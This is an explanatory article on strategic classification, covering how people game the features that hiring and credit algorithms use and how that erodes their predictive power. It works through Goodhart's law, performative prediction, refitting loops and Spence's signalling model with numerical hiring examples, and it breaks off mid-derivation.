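# How strategic manipulation of features erodes the predictive power of algorithmic decision rules

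## What does it mean to game a feature in a decision rule?

An algorithmic decision rule is a formula that turns what an organisation can observe about a person into a decision about them, such as whether to offer a job, a loan or a benefit. Organisations use such rules because they cannot directly observe what they most want to know, such as how well an applicant will work or whether a borrower will repay, so they predict it from features they can observe. People who learn which features affect the decision often change them. If they do so without changing the outcome the organisation wants to predict, they are gaming the rule, and its predictions may become less accurate than they were on the data used to design it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and computer scientists later took it up under the name strategic classification.

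Hiring for call centres shows the parts of the problem. *The Machine Readable Workforce* (MIT Technology Review, 2013) described Evolv, a San Francisco company that drew on tens of thousands of files on hourly employees. Applicants took a half-hour online test, which ranked them against the profile of a successful call-centre worker. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that employers now go well beyond questionnaires and widely use AI algorithms to assess applicants' answers in online interviews with no interviewer present.

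In either version, the employer is the *decision maker*, who sets the rule. Each applicant is an *agent*, who is subject to the rule and may respond to it. The *features* are whatever the employer can observe, from test answers to a university degree. The *type* is the hidden quality the employer wants to know, here the applicant's ability. The *decision rule* maps features to decisions, and the employer may publish it or keep it secret. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) build a small model from these pieces in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*. In their model, a firm pays a fixed wage and wants to hire only highly talented people, but it finds out who they are only after they have worked there for a while.

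### Why a fitted rule uses features that cause nothing

To build a rule, a firm starts with records of people whose outcomes it already knows, such as past hires, including their features when they applied and their later performance. It then chooses how much weight to put on each feature so that the predictions come as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. A feature gets weight only if it helps to tell good outcomes from bad ones beyond what the other features already show, whatever the reason it helps. Wang and colleagues note that designers of machine learning models typically care about accuracy and not about causality. The rule can therefore use a feature that is linked to good outcomes only by a coincidence of habit or background.

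Cornerstone OnDemand, a company that sells recruitment software, found an odd feature of this kind. According to Government Executive's *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015), its researchers analysed about 50,000 people who had taken its 45-minute online assessment and then got customer-service and sales jobs. Those who took the test in a browser that had not come with their computer, such as Firefox or Chrome, stayed in their jobs about 15 percent longer than those who used Safari or Internet Explorer, and they also performed better. Predicting who will stay is useful to call centres, which lose an estimated 45 percent of their staff each year.

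The researchers found nothing to suggest that the browser caused any of this. Michael Housman, the company's chief analytics officer, guessed that people who install a browser are informed consumers who make active choices. If Housman is right, the browser is a sign of what kind of person the applicant is, and an applicant who heard about the finding could install one in a few minutes without becoming that kind of person. Cornerstone's clients did not use browser choice in hiring because it would have looked too intrusive, so nobody found out how long the correlation would have lasted if they had.

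A feature that goes with the outcome in past data but does not cause it is a *correlational feature*. A *causal feature* is one that changes the outcome when it is itself really changed. Wang and colleagues use education as their causal feature and give wearing glasses as an example of a correlational one. They write a worker's performance as

$$W = \alpha \cdot [\text{high talent}] + \beta \cdot [\text{educated}],$$

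where each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the worker and 0 if it does not. Glasses appear nowhere in the formula. They can still predict performance, provided that talented people in the past data wore them more often. Wang and colleagues also assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so an uneducated worker of high talent outperforms an educated worker of low talent. That is why the firm still wants to know about talent even when it can see education.

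Past data often cannot show which kind a feature is. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that considers applicants' open-source contributions, the code they have written for public projects. (A start-up called Gild was already scoring programmers on their public code in 2013, MIT Technology Review reported.) Engineers may contribute more because they are already skilled, or they may become skilled by contributing. The records could show the same correlation either way, but contributing more makes an applicant a better engineer only in the second case.

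### Gaming and improvement

How agents respond to a rule depends on what a change costs them. *Manipulation cost* is what an agent must spend in money, effort or risk to change a feature by a given amount, and the usual assumption is that agents weigh this cost against what they stand to gain. In the notation of Miller and colleagues, an agent with features $x$ picks the change $a$ that maximises

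$$f(x+a) - c(a;x),$$

the decision that the rule $f$ assigns to the changed features, less the cost of changing them.

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, distinguish two ways in which agents differ. One is the *natural value* of the feature (they call it the "natural action"), the value it would have if no decision depended on it. The other is *gaming ability*, how far an agent moves the feature for a given reward, which is high when manipulation is easy for that agent. For a search engine, a page's natural value reflects its relevance to a query, while gaming ability reflects how easily or willingly its owners alter the page to rank higher.

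Whether a response counts as gaming depends on its effect on the outcome, not only on its cost. Miller and colleagues ask the counterfactual question of what a person's outcome would have been, given the features she started with, if she had changed them in this way. A response that changes the prediction but not the outcome is gaming, while one that also raises the outcome is *improvement*. For a whole population, they subtract the average outcome before people respond from the average afterwards. They class the rule as incentivising improvement if the difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. The average can hide widespread gaming, since the difference is still positive when a few people improve and a great many game the rule.

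Common sense does not always distinguish gaming from improvement. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality does not raise productivity, though an employer might expect it to.

Agents can often raise the same feature either by gaming it or by improving the quality it is meant to measure, so sorting the features in advance does not separate gaming from improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of an exam score. A student can raise it by learning the material, by drilling tricks that work only for that exam's format, or by cheating, and the examiner sees only the score. A job applicant can prepare for an interview by learning things that will help in the job, or by memorising answers found online.

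The decision rule affects whether people game a feature or improve what it measures. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, students divide limited effort among studying, cheating on the test, and looking up homework answers. Studying raises both their test and homework marks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an hour of studying adds 3 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 5 points to the test, and an hour of looking up answers adds 4 points to the homework. If the teacher grades on the test alone, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If the teacher adds the two marks, an hour of studying adds 6 points, more than either alternative.

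People can improve even when a decision rule rewards a feature that has no effect on the outcome. Miller and colleagues work through a case with three linked variables, which one can read as practice, skill and a test score. Practice raises skill and skill raises the score, but the score has no effect on skill, and the firm looks only at the score. If raising practice and the score together is easier than raising the score alone, applicants do some of both, and their skill goes up. If practice does not make the score easier to raise, they raise only the score. Wang and colleagues rule out such improvement by assuming that agents can raise a correlational feature only by gaming it.

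Much of the earlier literature assumed that every response to a decision rule is gaming. In the classical models that *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes, agents can change their features but not their outcomes. Later models allow improvement, but they generally require the designer to specify beforehand which features or changes can produce it, and designers often don't know. The 2026 model removes this requirement. It allows for both manipulation and a chance of real improvement, and the cases in which agents manipulate depend on the decision rule.

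The word "gaming" also implies blame, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Burrell and colleagues' argument that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise some control over a rule that affects them. Miller and colleagues' definition depends only on whether the outcome changes.

### A hiring example in numbers

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 400 of high ability and 600 of low ability. The firm cannot see ability, but it can see one correlational feature, such as wearing glasses. The feature is present in 80 percent of the high-ability applicants and 20 percent of the low-ability ones. Nobody has yet changed it in response to the rule.

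| | Has the feature | Lacks the feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ability | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Low ability | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

Before looking at the feature, the firm can only say of each applicant that the chance of high ability is 40 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance once the firm has looked:

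$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{feature}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.32}{0.44} \approx 73\%$$

$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{no feature}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.08}{0.56} \approx 14\%$$

The table gives the same figures, as 320 out of 440 and 80 out of 560. The 80 percent is the share of high-ability people who have the feature, while the 73 percent is the share of people with the feature who have high ability, which also depends on the share of applicants who have high ability. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants had high ability and the feature were just as common within each group, 80 of the 260 people with the feature, or 31 percent, would have high ability.

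A firm that hires everyone with the feature and rejects everyone else gets 800 of its 1,000 decisions right. It hires 120 people it would rather have rejected and turns away 80 it would rather have hired. If the firm couldn't see the feature, it could do no better than reject everyone, which would be right 600 times.

The feature also makes hiring profitable. Suppose a high-ability worker produces 100, a low-ability worker produces nothing, and the wage is 50. An applicant picked at random produces 40 on average and is not worth hiring, but an applicant with the feature produces about 73. Hiring all 440 applicants with the feature brings in 32,000 and costs 22,000 in wages, for a profit of 10,000. Wang and colleagues restrict their model to cases like this, where the feature changes the hiring decision. With these proportions, the wage must be between 40 and 73 percent of the difference in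 output between the two types. The whole profit depends on the feature being more common among high-ability applicants (80 percent) than low-ability ones (20 percent), and low-ability applicants could close that gap by buying a pair of frames.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists met the general problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by measures of the money supply that had moved predictably with the rest of the economy. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed that the measure each bank chose was almost always the one whose relationship with the economy broke down most. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls turning this into "a jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference. Frankel and Kartik quote the 1975 wording, which says that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed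 upon it ...". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an article about the auditing of British universities. The Lucas critique, which has more theory behind it, comes from Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Lucas argued that the relationships in an economic model result from people's decisions, which change when policy changes, so a new policy alters the relationships that economists estimated under the old one.

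Neither Goodhart's law nor the Lucas critique specifies when a particular feature will stop predicting, or how much information the decision maker will lose. Working that out requires a model of who manipulates and at what cost. For example, in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) derive the bias in predictions when a designer fits a rule to unmanipulated data and agents later manipulate the features at a known cost. Frankel and Kartik point out that under some patterns of cost, the decision maker still learns every agent's type exactly, even though agents manipulate their features.

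## How does a feature stop predicting once people respond to it?

A feature loses predictive power when people who lacked it acquire it but their outcomes don't change. Organisations often react by collecting new data and fitting a new rule, and people then respond to that rule. The feature's long-run predictive power depends on where this cycle leads.

### The refitting loop

Frankel and Kartik start with a designer who fits a rule to past data and does not expect manipulation. Once the rule is in force, some agents raise the feature, and the estimate no longer holds for current applicants. A more sophisticated designer notices the change and refits the rule to new data, which sets off another round of responses.

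Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, wrote this loop as a formula. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights of the rule in round $t$, let $D(\theta_t)$ be the data that come in while that rule is in force, and let $\ell(Z;\theta)$ be the penalty for a wrong prediction about a person $Z$. The next rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta),$$

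which means that the new weights are the best fit to the data that the old weights produced. A *fixed point* is a rule that comes out of this step unchanged. An organisation that has reached one sees nothing in its data that would make it change the rule, but the rule may still predict badly, because even the best fit to uninformative data is a poor predictor. The formula also takes for granted that the organisation learns everybody's outcome. An employer normally sees only the performance of the people it hired.

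### When changing a feature pays

Suppose that being accepted is worth $g$ to an applicant, and that changing her features from $x$ to $x'$ costs her $c(x,x')$. She makes the change if

$$g \times \big[P(\text{accept} \mid x') - P(\text{accept} \mid x)\big] > c(x,x').$$

A person's incentive to change a feature depends on how much the change would raise their probability of acceptance. Someone the firm would accept anyway has no reason to make the change, and neither does someone it would still reject afterward.

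The trade-off in Miller and colleagues' formula goes back to *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the paper that gave the field its name. It describes a game in which Jury publishes a rule $f$ and Contestant, who knows the rule, picks the features $x'$ that maximise $f(x') - c(x,x')$, where $c$ is the cost of changing $x$ to $x'$. Because $f$ is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, and Contestant moves only if the cheapest way to get accepted costs less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to match the correct label for each person's original features. In the paper's example, a school selects pupils by the number of books their parents own, which correlates with success at school. Parents with 50 books could get to 100 for the price of 50 more.

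Jury moves first and knows the costs, so in principle it can work out the responses in advance and skip the loop. But Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general cost functions, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no fast method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, can't be found in polynomial time unless P equals another complexity class, PLS.

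### The hiring example with equal costs

In the hiring example, 320 of the 400 high-ability applicants and 120 of the 600 low-ability ones wear glasses, so a firm that hires everyone with glasses judges 80 percent of applicants correctly. Suppose the firm publishes this rule, and a pair of frames costs every applicant a tenth of what the job is worth to them. The result can be very different if the cost differs between the two types. Wang and colleagues similarly assume that the cost of changing their correlational feature is the same for both types and close to zero.

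Buying frames raises an applicant's chance of a job from 0 to 1. The gain is ten times the cost, so all 560 people without glasses buy them. Of these buyers, 480 have low ability, because far more low-ability than high-ability people lacked glasses to begin with. The low-ability buyers are no better at gaming the rule than the others.

All 1,000 applicants now wear glasses and 400 of them have high ability, so the share of glasses wearers with high ability has fallen from 73 percent to the base rate of 40 percent. If the firm keeps its rule, it hires everyone, pays 50,000 in wages for 40,000 of output, and gets only 400 decisions right. Its best option now is to reject everyone, as it would if it could not see the feature, so its best attainable accuracy has dropped from 80 percent to 60 percent.

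A firm that refits its rule to these data will therefore stop hiring on glasses. The next year's applicants then have no reason to buy frames, so glasses are again more common among those with high ability. When the firm refits to the new data, it starts hiring on glasses again, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Repeated refitting makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

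### A fixed point at even odds

The cycle has an equilibrium if the firm can hire only some of the people with glasses. If the wage is 50 and high-ability workers produce 100, the firm breaks even when half of the people with glasses have high ability. It wants to hire all of them if the share is higher and none if it is lower. Hiring only some is a best response only when the share is exactly half, because the firm then earns the same however many it hires.

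Let $s$ be the fraction of people without glasses who buy them, and suppose it is the same for both types. The share of high ability among people with glasses is one half when

$$\frac{320 + 80s}{440 + 560s} = \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad s = \frac{1}{2}.$$

So 40 high-ability and 240 low-ability applicants buy frames, which brings each type to 360 people with glasses. For some to buy and others not to, the expected gain from buying frames must equal their price. If the firm accepts a person with glasses with probability $q$, this requires $gq = c$, or $q = c/g$. In the example, $q$ is 10 percent, so the firm hires 72 of the 720 people with glasses.

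| | Nobody responds | Everyone acquires the feature | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ability people with the feature | 320 | 400 | 360 |
| Low-ability people with the feature | 120 | 600 | 360 |
| Share of high ability, with the feature | 73% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of high ability, without it | 14% | nobody left | 14% |
| Best attainable accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Best attainable profit | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

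Glasses still correlate strongly with ability at the fixed point, where people with glasses are more than three times as likely to have high ability as people without. But the feature is worth nothing to the firm, which gets 600 decisions right and makes no profit whether it hires everyone with glasses or nobody at all. Information has value only if it leads to better decisions, and here the odds of high ability never rise above the firm's break-even point, even for people with glasses. An organisation that checks only whether a feature still correlates with the outcome can miss this loss of value.

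The result holds even if the two types buy at different rates. Low-ability buyers have to outnumber high-ability buyers by 200 to bring the share down to one half, and accuracy is 60 percent whenever they do. The price of the frames doesn't matter to the firm as long as it is below the value of the job, but applicants get fewer jobs when frames are cheaper. If frames cost a hundredth of the value of the job, the firm would hire about 7 people.

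Neither side needs to calculate its equilibrium strategy. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) also finds that a defender facing an attacker has to randomise in equilibrium. It compares this with sport, where players randomise at equilibrium rates, probably because they learn how often their opponents make each move.

The firm could do better if it could commit to hiring slightly fewer than 10 percent of the people with glasses. Nobody would then buy frames, the share of glasses wearers with high ability would stay at 73 percent, and about 44 hires would bring in a profit of nearly 1,000. But a firm that sees 73 percent in its data will want to hire all 440. More generally, Braverman and Garg (2020) find in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* that random acceptance can remove the incentive to change features but is not a stable best response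 for the decision maker.

### When refitting settles down

In the hiring example, refitting leads to a cycle because the response is all or nothing. Nobody buys frames when the acceptance probability is just below 10 percent, and everyone does when it is just above. Perdomo and colleagues show that refitting converges if responses are gradual enough. They measure this with a number $\varepsilon$, which limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the weights. The result also depends on the loss function, where $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply it curves around its minimum and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change. Refitting from two different rules produces new rules that are at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as far apart as the original two. When this factor is below 1, every round brings the rule closer to a single fixed point. With a factor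 of one half, ten rounds cut the distance to that point to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

One simulation used the credit records of 18,357 people. Applicants could change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and shifted each by $\varepsilon$ times its weight in the rule. The rule was then refit to the changed data, and the cycle repeated. It settled within a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small, but never settled when $\varepsilon$ was large. Everyone shifted a given feature by the same amount, so the ranking of applicants on each feature did not change. The failure to settle therefore came from the refitting and is a separate problem from the loss of information.

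A feature can also keep some of its predictive power after people respond to it. In an illustration from Frankel and Kartik, the naive rule gives the feature a weight of 1. After agents respond and the designer refits the rule until it stops changing, the weight is 0.7.

### Which features go first

Most rules use several features, and agents have to choose which to change. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, work out the choice for a rule that adds up weighted features and accepts everyone above a threshold. Let $w_i$ be the weight of feature $i$, and suppose that changing it by some amount costs $c_i$ times the square of that amount, so that each further step is more expensive than the last. An agent who can afford to reach the threshold then changes feature $i$ by

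$$\frac{\text{shortfall}}{\sum_j w_j^2 / c_j} \times \frac{w_i}{c_i}.$$

The first factor is the same for every feature, so the change is proportional to weight divided by cost.

In an example with invented numbers, an applicant is 11 points short, and the firm gives a weight of 0.6 to a work test and 0.4 to keywords in the CV. The cost coefficients are 6 for the test and 1 for the keywords. Under the formula, she raises her test score by 5 points and her keyword score by 20. Her keyword score rises four times as much, although keywords carry less weight. If each point instead costs the same as the one before, at 6 for the test and 1 for keywords, she changes only the feature with the lowest cost per point added to her total. Each such point costs 10 through the test and 2.5 through keywords, so she raises her keyword score by 27.5 points and leaves her test score unchanged.

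Fitting a rule to past data ignores how easily people can change a feature, so the features most vulnerable to manipulation are those that predicted well in the past and are easy to change. Refitting the rule tends to move weight away from them. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper that simulates credit scoring, applicants respond to the model by replacing their changeable features with those of another person picked at random. The data then contain the same person with the same outcome but different values for these features. The paper's explanation is that the model therefore comes to rely more on the features that applicants cannot change.

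### Do people respond as the theory assumes?

The models so far assume that agents know the rule, know their costs and choose exactly the best response. If the rule is a threshold, such agents move just far enough to be accepted or not at all, so scores should pile up at the threshold and leave a gap below it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) cites data that lack this pattern. In 2003, lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best loans, but the distribution of scores ran smoothly through that number. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, but there is no significant jump at the rounding points, even though restaurants can post fake reviews.

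Until 2012, scores on New York's high-school exit exams bunched just above the pass marks because teachers raised scores that fell just short while grading. The teachers knew the cutoff and fully controlled the score. The bunching disappeared after a grading reform took that control away. A smooth distribution of scores is evidence against the version of the theory in which people move exactly to the cutoff, but it does not rule out manipulation, because people who aim imprecisely produce no bunching.

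How agents respond affects whether repeated refitting settles on a threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if a random share of agents, however small, never responds and the rest respond exactly, a threshold on a single score has no fixed point, meaning a value that stays optimal after agents respond to it. The responders leave a gap just below the threshold, so the firm can lower it and classify the non-responders better without changing how it classifies the responders. Unqualified responders can then reach the lower threshold, and the firm raises it again. If agents instead aim with some random error, there is a fixed point, at least a local one.

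With a yes-or-no feature, as in the hiring example, people who never respond can have the opposite effect. Suppose 70 percent of the applicants without glasses would never buy them, and the other 30 percent buy them as before. The share of people with glasses who have high ability then falls only to 57 percent. The firm still hires everyone with glasses, with an accuracy of 68 percent and a profit of 4,000. The feature keeps some of its value whenever more than half of the people who lack it never acquire it.

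Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether people who respond to a decision rule work on the right features. They asked 100 Americans to divide ten hours of preparation for a college application among two or four features, and showed them a bar chart of the true weights. When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 participants found the best division, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights were unequal. With four unequal features, participants on average spent about four hours too few on the most important one, and 18 of 24 spent time on a feature that deserved none. The task was hypothetical. If people behave like this when a real decision is at stake, they will manipulate the most heavily weighted feature less than the theory predicts, and will also manipulate features that it predicts they will leave alone.

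Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a firm can be worse off when people game its rule clumsily than when they respond with perfect rationality. This can happen, for instance, if many qualified people misjudge the weights and stop short of the threshold.

A firm that tries to anticipate manipulation can also go wrong by assuming that applicants are rational. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, simulated agents who weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge their chances from a rough personal reference point, and overrate small probabilities. A firm that expects rational gaming may reject qualified people because it guards against changes that discouraged applicants never make. It may also accept unqualified applicants who change their features more than a rational agent would. Across six datasets, classifiers trained for rational agents were 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points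 less accurate when the agents had these biases. On the credit data, accuracy fell from 76 to 70 percent, while a classifier trained to account for the biases reached 82 percent. The simulated agents had the kinds of bias that this classifier was built for, so the experiment shows how much accuracy is lost through a wrong assumption but doesn't show how common the biases are.

Loss aversion alone would not restore the feature's predictive power in the hiring example. If applicants count each unit of cost as 2.25 units, the default value in these experiments, they buy frames only when the chance of a job is at least 22.5 percent, instead of 10 percent. At the fixed point the firm hires more people, but half of those with glasses still have low ability, and the firm still gains nothing from checking for glasses.

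Applicants may also copy other people instead of responding to the rule directly. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models agents who look for accepted people who resemble them and change their own features until they are close enough to expect the same decision. An applicant who has never heard that glasses matter could start wearing them because the people who got hired do. Her response then depends on whom she can see, and the paper proves that no function of only her own features and the rule can describe it. This undercuts the assumption, required by the convergence result for refitting, that the same rule always produces the same data. A firm that returns to an old rule may get different applicants than before, because there are now more accepted people to copy.

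## Why does it matter who can manipulate cheaply?

In the hiring example, glasses lost their value to the firm because every applicant could buy frames cheaply. But how hard a feature is to change often depends on the quality the decision maker wants to measure. A professional certificate, for instance, may take an able applicant a weekend and a less able one several months, even if preparing for it teaches nothing useful. Manipulation can then make the feature more informative. It makes the feature less informative if the applicants the firm would rather reject can acquire it more easily than the others.

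### Four patterns of cost in the hiring example

Suppose the firm publicly commits to hiring everyone with the feature. The 80 high-ability and 480 low-ability applicants who lack the feature acquire it if it costs them less than the job is worth to them. For simplicity, assume the cost is the same for everyone of the same ability. This leaves four possible patterns.

| Who can afford the feature | High-ability holders | Low-ability holders | Share of high ability, with the feature | Share of high ability, without it | Correct decisions | Profit |
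|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 320 | 120 | 73% | 14% | 800 | 10,000 |
| Everyone | 400 | 600 | 40% | nobody left | 400 | −10,000 |
| Only high-ability applicants | 400 | 120 | 77% | 0% | 880 | 14,000 |
| Only low-ability applicants | 320 | 600 | 35% | 100% | 320 | −14,000 |

If only high-ability applicants can acquire the feature through manipulation, manipulation helps the firm. The firm wants to hire all 80 people who acquire it, and would otherwise have turned them away. They have gamed the rule, since their ability is the same as before, but they have also made its predictions more accurate. The firm's only remaining mistake is hiring the 120 low-ability applicants who had the feature from the start.

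If only low-ability applicants can manipulate the feature, its meaning reverses. They all acquire it, so anyone without it must have high ability. A firm that noticed this could hire the 80 people without the feature and reject everyone else. It would make 680 correct decisions and a profit of 4,000, which is better than it could do if everyone had acquired the feature. But once the firm hires people without the feature, low-ability applicants have no reason to acquire it, and next year only 14 percent of the people without it will have high ability.

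In this example, the firm's long-run loss from refitting its rule therefore also depends on whether low-ability applicants can acquire the feature. If only high-ability applicants can, the rule is already a fixed point: 77 percent of holders have high ability, so the firm keeps hiring them, and next year's high-ability applicants acquire the feature again. If only low-ability applicants can, refitting leads to the same kind of fixed point as when everyone can, with a best attainable accuracy of 60 percent.

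The pattern can change even if the applicants don't. Suppose the feature costs low-ability applicants 20 percent more than the job is worth to them. If the job becomes 25 percent more valuable, they start to acquire the feature too, and a feature that was more informative than it had been without manipulation becomes useless. A fall in the cost has the same effect, for instance when a new tool does the work for everyone, as AI now does in writing job applications.

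### Spence's signalling model

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is based on the pattern in which only able people find a feature worth acquiring. Spence calls a feature that applicants can change a *signal* and one that they can't, such as age, an *index*. The cost of a signal includes time and mental strain as well as money. Spence's "critical assumption" is that this cost is lower for more productive people. Otherwise, everyone facing the same wages would invest equally in the signal, and employers couldn't use it to tell applicants apart.

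In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers has productivity 1 and the other has productivity 2. An amount $y$ of education costs the less productive group $y$ and the more productive group $y/2$, and it does not affect either group's productivity. The employer pays 2 to everyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else. Workers therefore choose either 0 or $y^*$, because education raises their pay only if it reaches the threshold, and any beyond that adds cost without raising pay further.

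The less productive group does without education if $1 > 2 - y^*$, and the more productive group acquires it if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold when

$$1 < y^* < 2.$$

At a threshold of 1.5, for example, a less productive worker who got the education would keep 0.5 after costs, so she prefers the wage of 1 without it. A more productive worker would keep 1.25, so she gets the education. The employer can then infer each worker's productivity exactly from education, even though education has no effect on productivity. The data match the employer's beliefs about education, so the rule is a fixed point. Economists call this *separation*, because different types end up with different values of the feature. If the threshold were below 1, both groups would reach it, which is called *pooling*.

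Suppose frames cost low-ability applicants a fifth of what the job is worth and high-ability applicants a tenth. Frames are then cheaper for the more able, as Spence requires, but both groups still buy them. Spence's employer can ask for more education until the less able group gives up. The firm in the hiring example can't raise its requirement in this way, because applicants either wear glasses or don't. With a yes-or-no feature and a fixed rule, the feature separates the groups only if it costs able people less and the value of the job lies between the two groups' costs.

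The general version of Spence's assumption is the *single-crossing condition*. As Frankel and Kartik state it, the decision maker wants to give better decisions to higher types, and raising the feature a little further costs higher types less. The name comes from a graph with education on the horizontal axis and the wage on the vertical axis, where each line joins the combinations that a worker finds equally good. In Spence's example, the line rises by 1 per unit of education for a less productive worker and by one half for a more productive one, so a line for one type of worker crosses a line for the other only once. To the right of the crossing, a more productive worker would accept some offers that a less productive one would refuse.

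Under this pattern of costs, the decision maker can learn every agent's type despite manipulation, and Frankel and Kartik point out that no rule could be more accurate. This accuracy comes at the workers' expense. If the two groups in Spence's example are equally large and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average productivity of 1.5. With a threshold of 1.5, the less productive group gets 1 and the more productive group keeps 1.25 after the cost of signaling, so both are worse off. A higher threshold within the range makes the more productive group spend more on signaling but gives the employer no new information.

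Spence also notes that a feature may work as a signal for some jobs and not for others, because it can be easier to produce for people with one ability but no easier for people with another. If long essays come easily to people who write well, an essay may help a newspaper choose reporters, but it will help a hospital less in choosing surgeons.

### When gaming ability is separate from quality

Single crossing fails when people of the same quality differ in how easily they can manipulate. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, analyse a case of this kind in which the person who manipulates the feature is the worker's supervisor. The firm sets the worker's pay partly by the supervisor's rating. The supervisor likes some workers and dislikes others, and the firm can't observe these feelings. It compares the rating with its own information about the worker and cuts the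 supervisor's pay if the two differ. In this model, the supervisor adds a bias to the rating equal to

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{liking for the worker} \times \text{weight of the rating in the worker's pay}}{\text{penalty for bias}}.$$

Unlike ordinary measurement error, the bias depends on how the firm uses the rating. If the rating has no effect on pay, the supervisor has no reason to distort it. The more pay depends on the rating, the less the firm can learn from it about performance. Prendergast and Topel cite evidence that supervisors distort ratings more when money depends on them. In a 1987 study they cite, Bjerke and colleagues found that Navy supervisors considered the consequences of a high or low rating and distorted it to get the result they wanted.

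The average bias does no harm in this model, because a firm that knows its supervisors add five points on average can subtract five points from every rating. The firm can't correct for variation around the average, because it doesn't know which workers the supervisor likes. Prendergast and Topel apply this to prejudice. If supervisors' feelings vary more towards women than towards men, women's ratings will be less informative, even if supervisors are equally favourable to both on average.

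Frankel and Kartik use the same structure for agents who manipulate their own features. An agent's observed feature is

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma,$$

where $\eta$ is the feature's natural value, $\gamma$ is the agent's gaming ability, and $\beta$ is the weight the rule puts on the feature. The number $m$ is the same for everyone and measures how easy the feature is to manipulate or how much is at stake. The decision maker wants to know $\eta$, so the natural value is itself the hidden type in this model.

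The formula follows from how the agent weighs reward against cost. Each unit of $x$ adds $\beta$ to the reward, and moving the feature away from its natural value costs $(x-\eta)^2/(2m\gamma)$. The marginal cost of $x$ is therefore $(x-\eta)/(m\gamma)$, and the agent stops where this equals $\beta$, at $x - \eta = m\beta\gamma$. Gaming ability can stand for skill or for money to spend on manipulation. It can also stand for how much the agent wants the reward, since someone who values it twice as much moves as far as someone whose costs are half as high.

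Two imaginary students show why this breaks single crossing. Anna has a natural test score of 10 and a gaming ability of 1. Ben has a natural score of 8 and a gaming ability of 3. Let $m$ be 1.

| Weight on the test | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 |

Up to a score of 11, Anna needs less effort than Ben to gain the next point because Ben has to start lower, but above 11 Ben needs less. Neither student finds manipulation easier at every score, so the examiner can't set a score that, in every such pair, only the better student finds worth reaching. At a weight of 1, the examiner can't tell the two apart, and at a weight of 2 the weaker student comes out ahead.

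### How much information survives

Frankel and Kartik measure the loss across a whole population with $R^2$, the share of the variation in natural values that the best linear prediction from $x$ accounts for. It is 1 if that prediction is exactly right for everyone and 0 if it is no better than guessing the average for everyone. With a single feature, $R^2$ is the square of the correlation between $x$ and $\eta$.

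Let $\sigma_\eta$ and $\sigma_\gamma$ be the standard deviations of natural value and gaming ability, which measure how widely each varies between people, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two. The formula for $x$ gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,\eta) = \sigma_\eta^2 + m\beta\rho\,\sigma_\eta\sigma_\gamma,$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \sigma_\eta^2 + 2m\beta\rho\,\sigma_\eta\sigma_\gamma + m^2\beta^2\sigma_\gamma^2.$$

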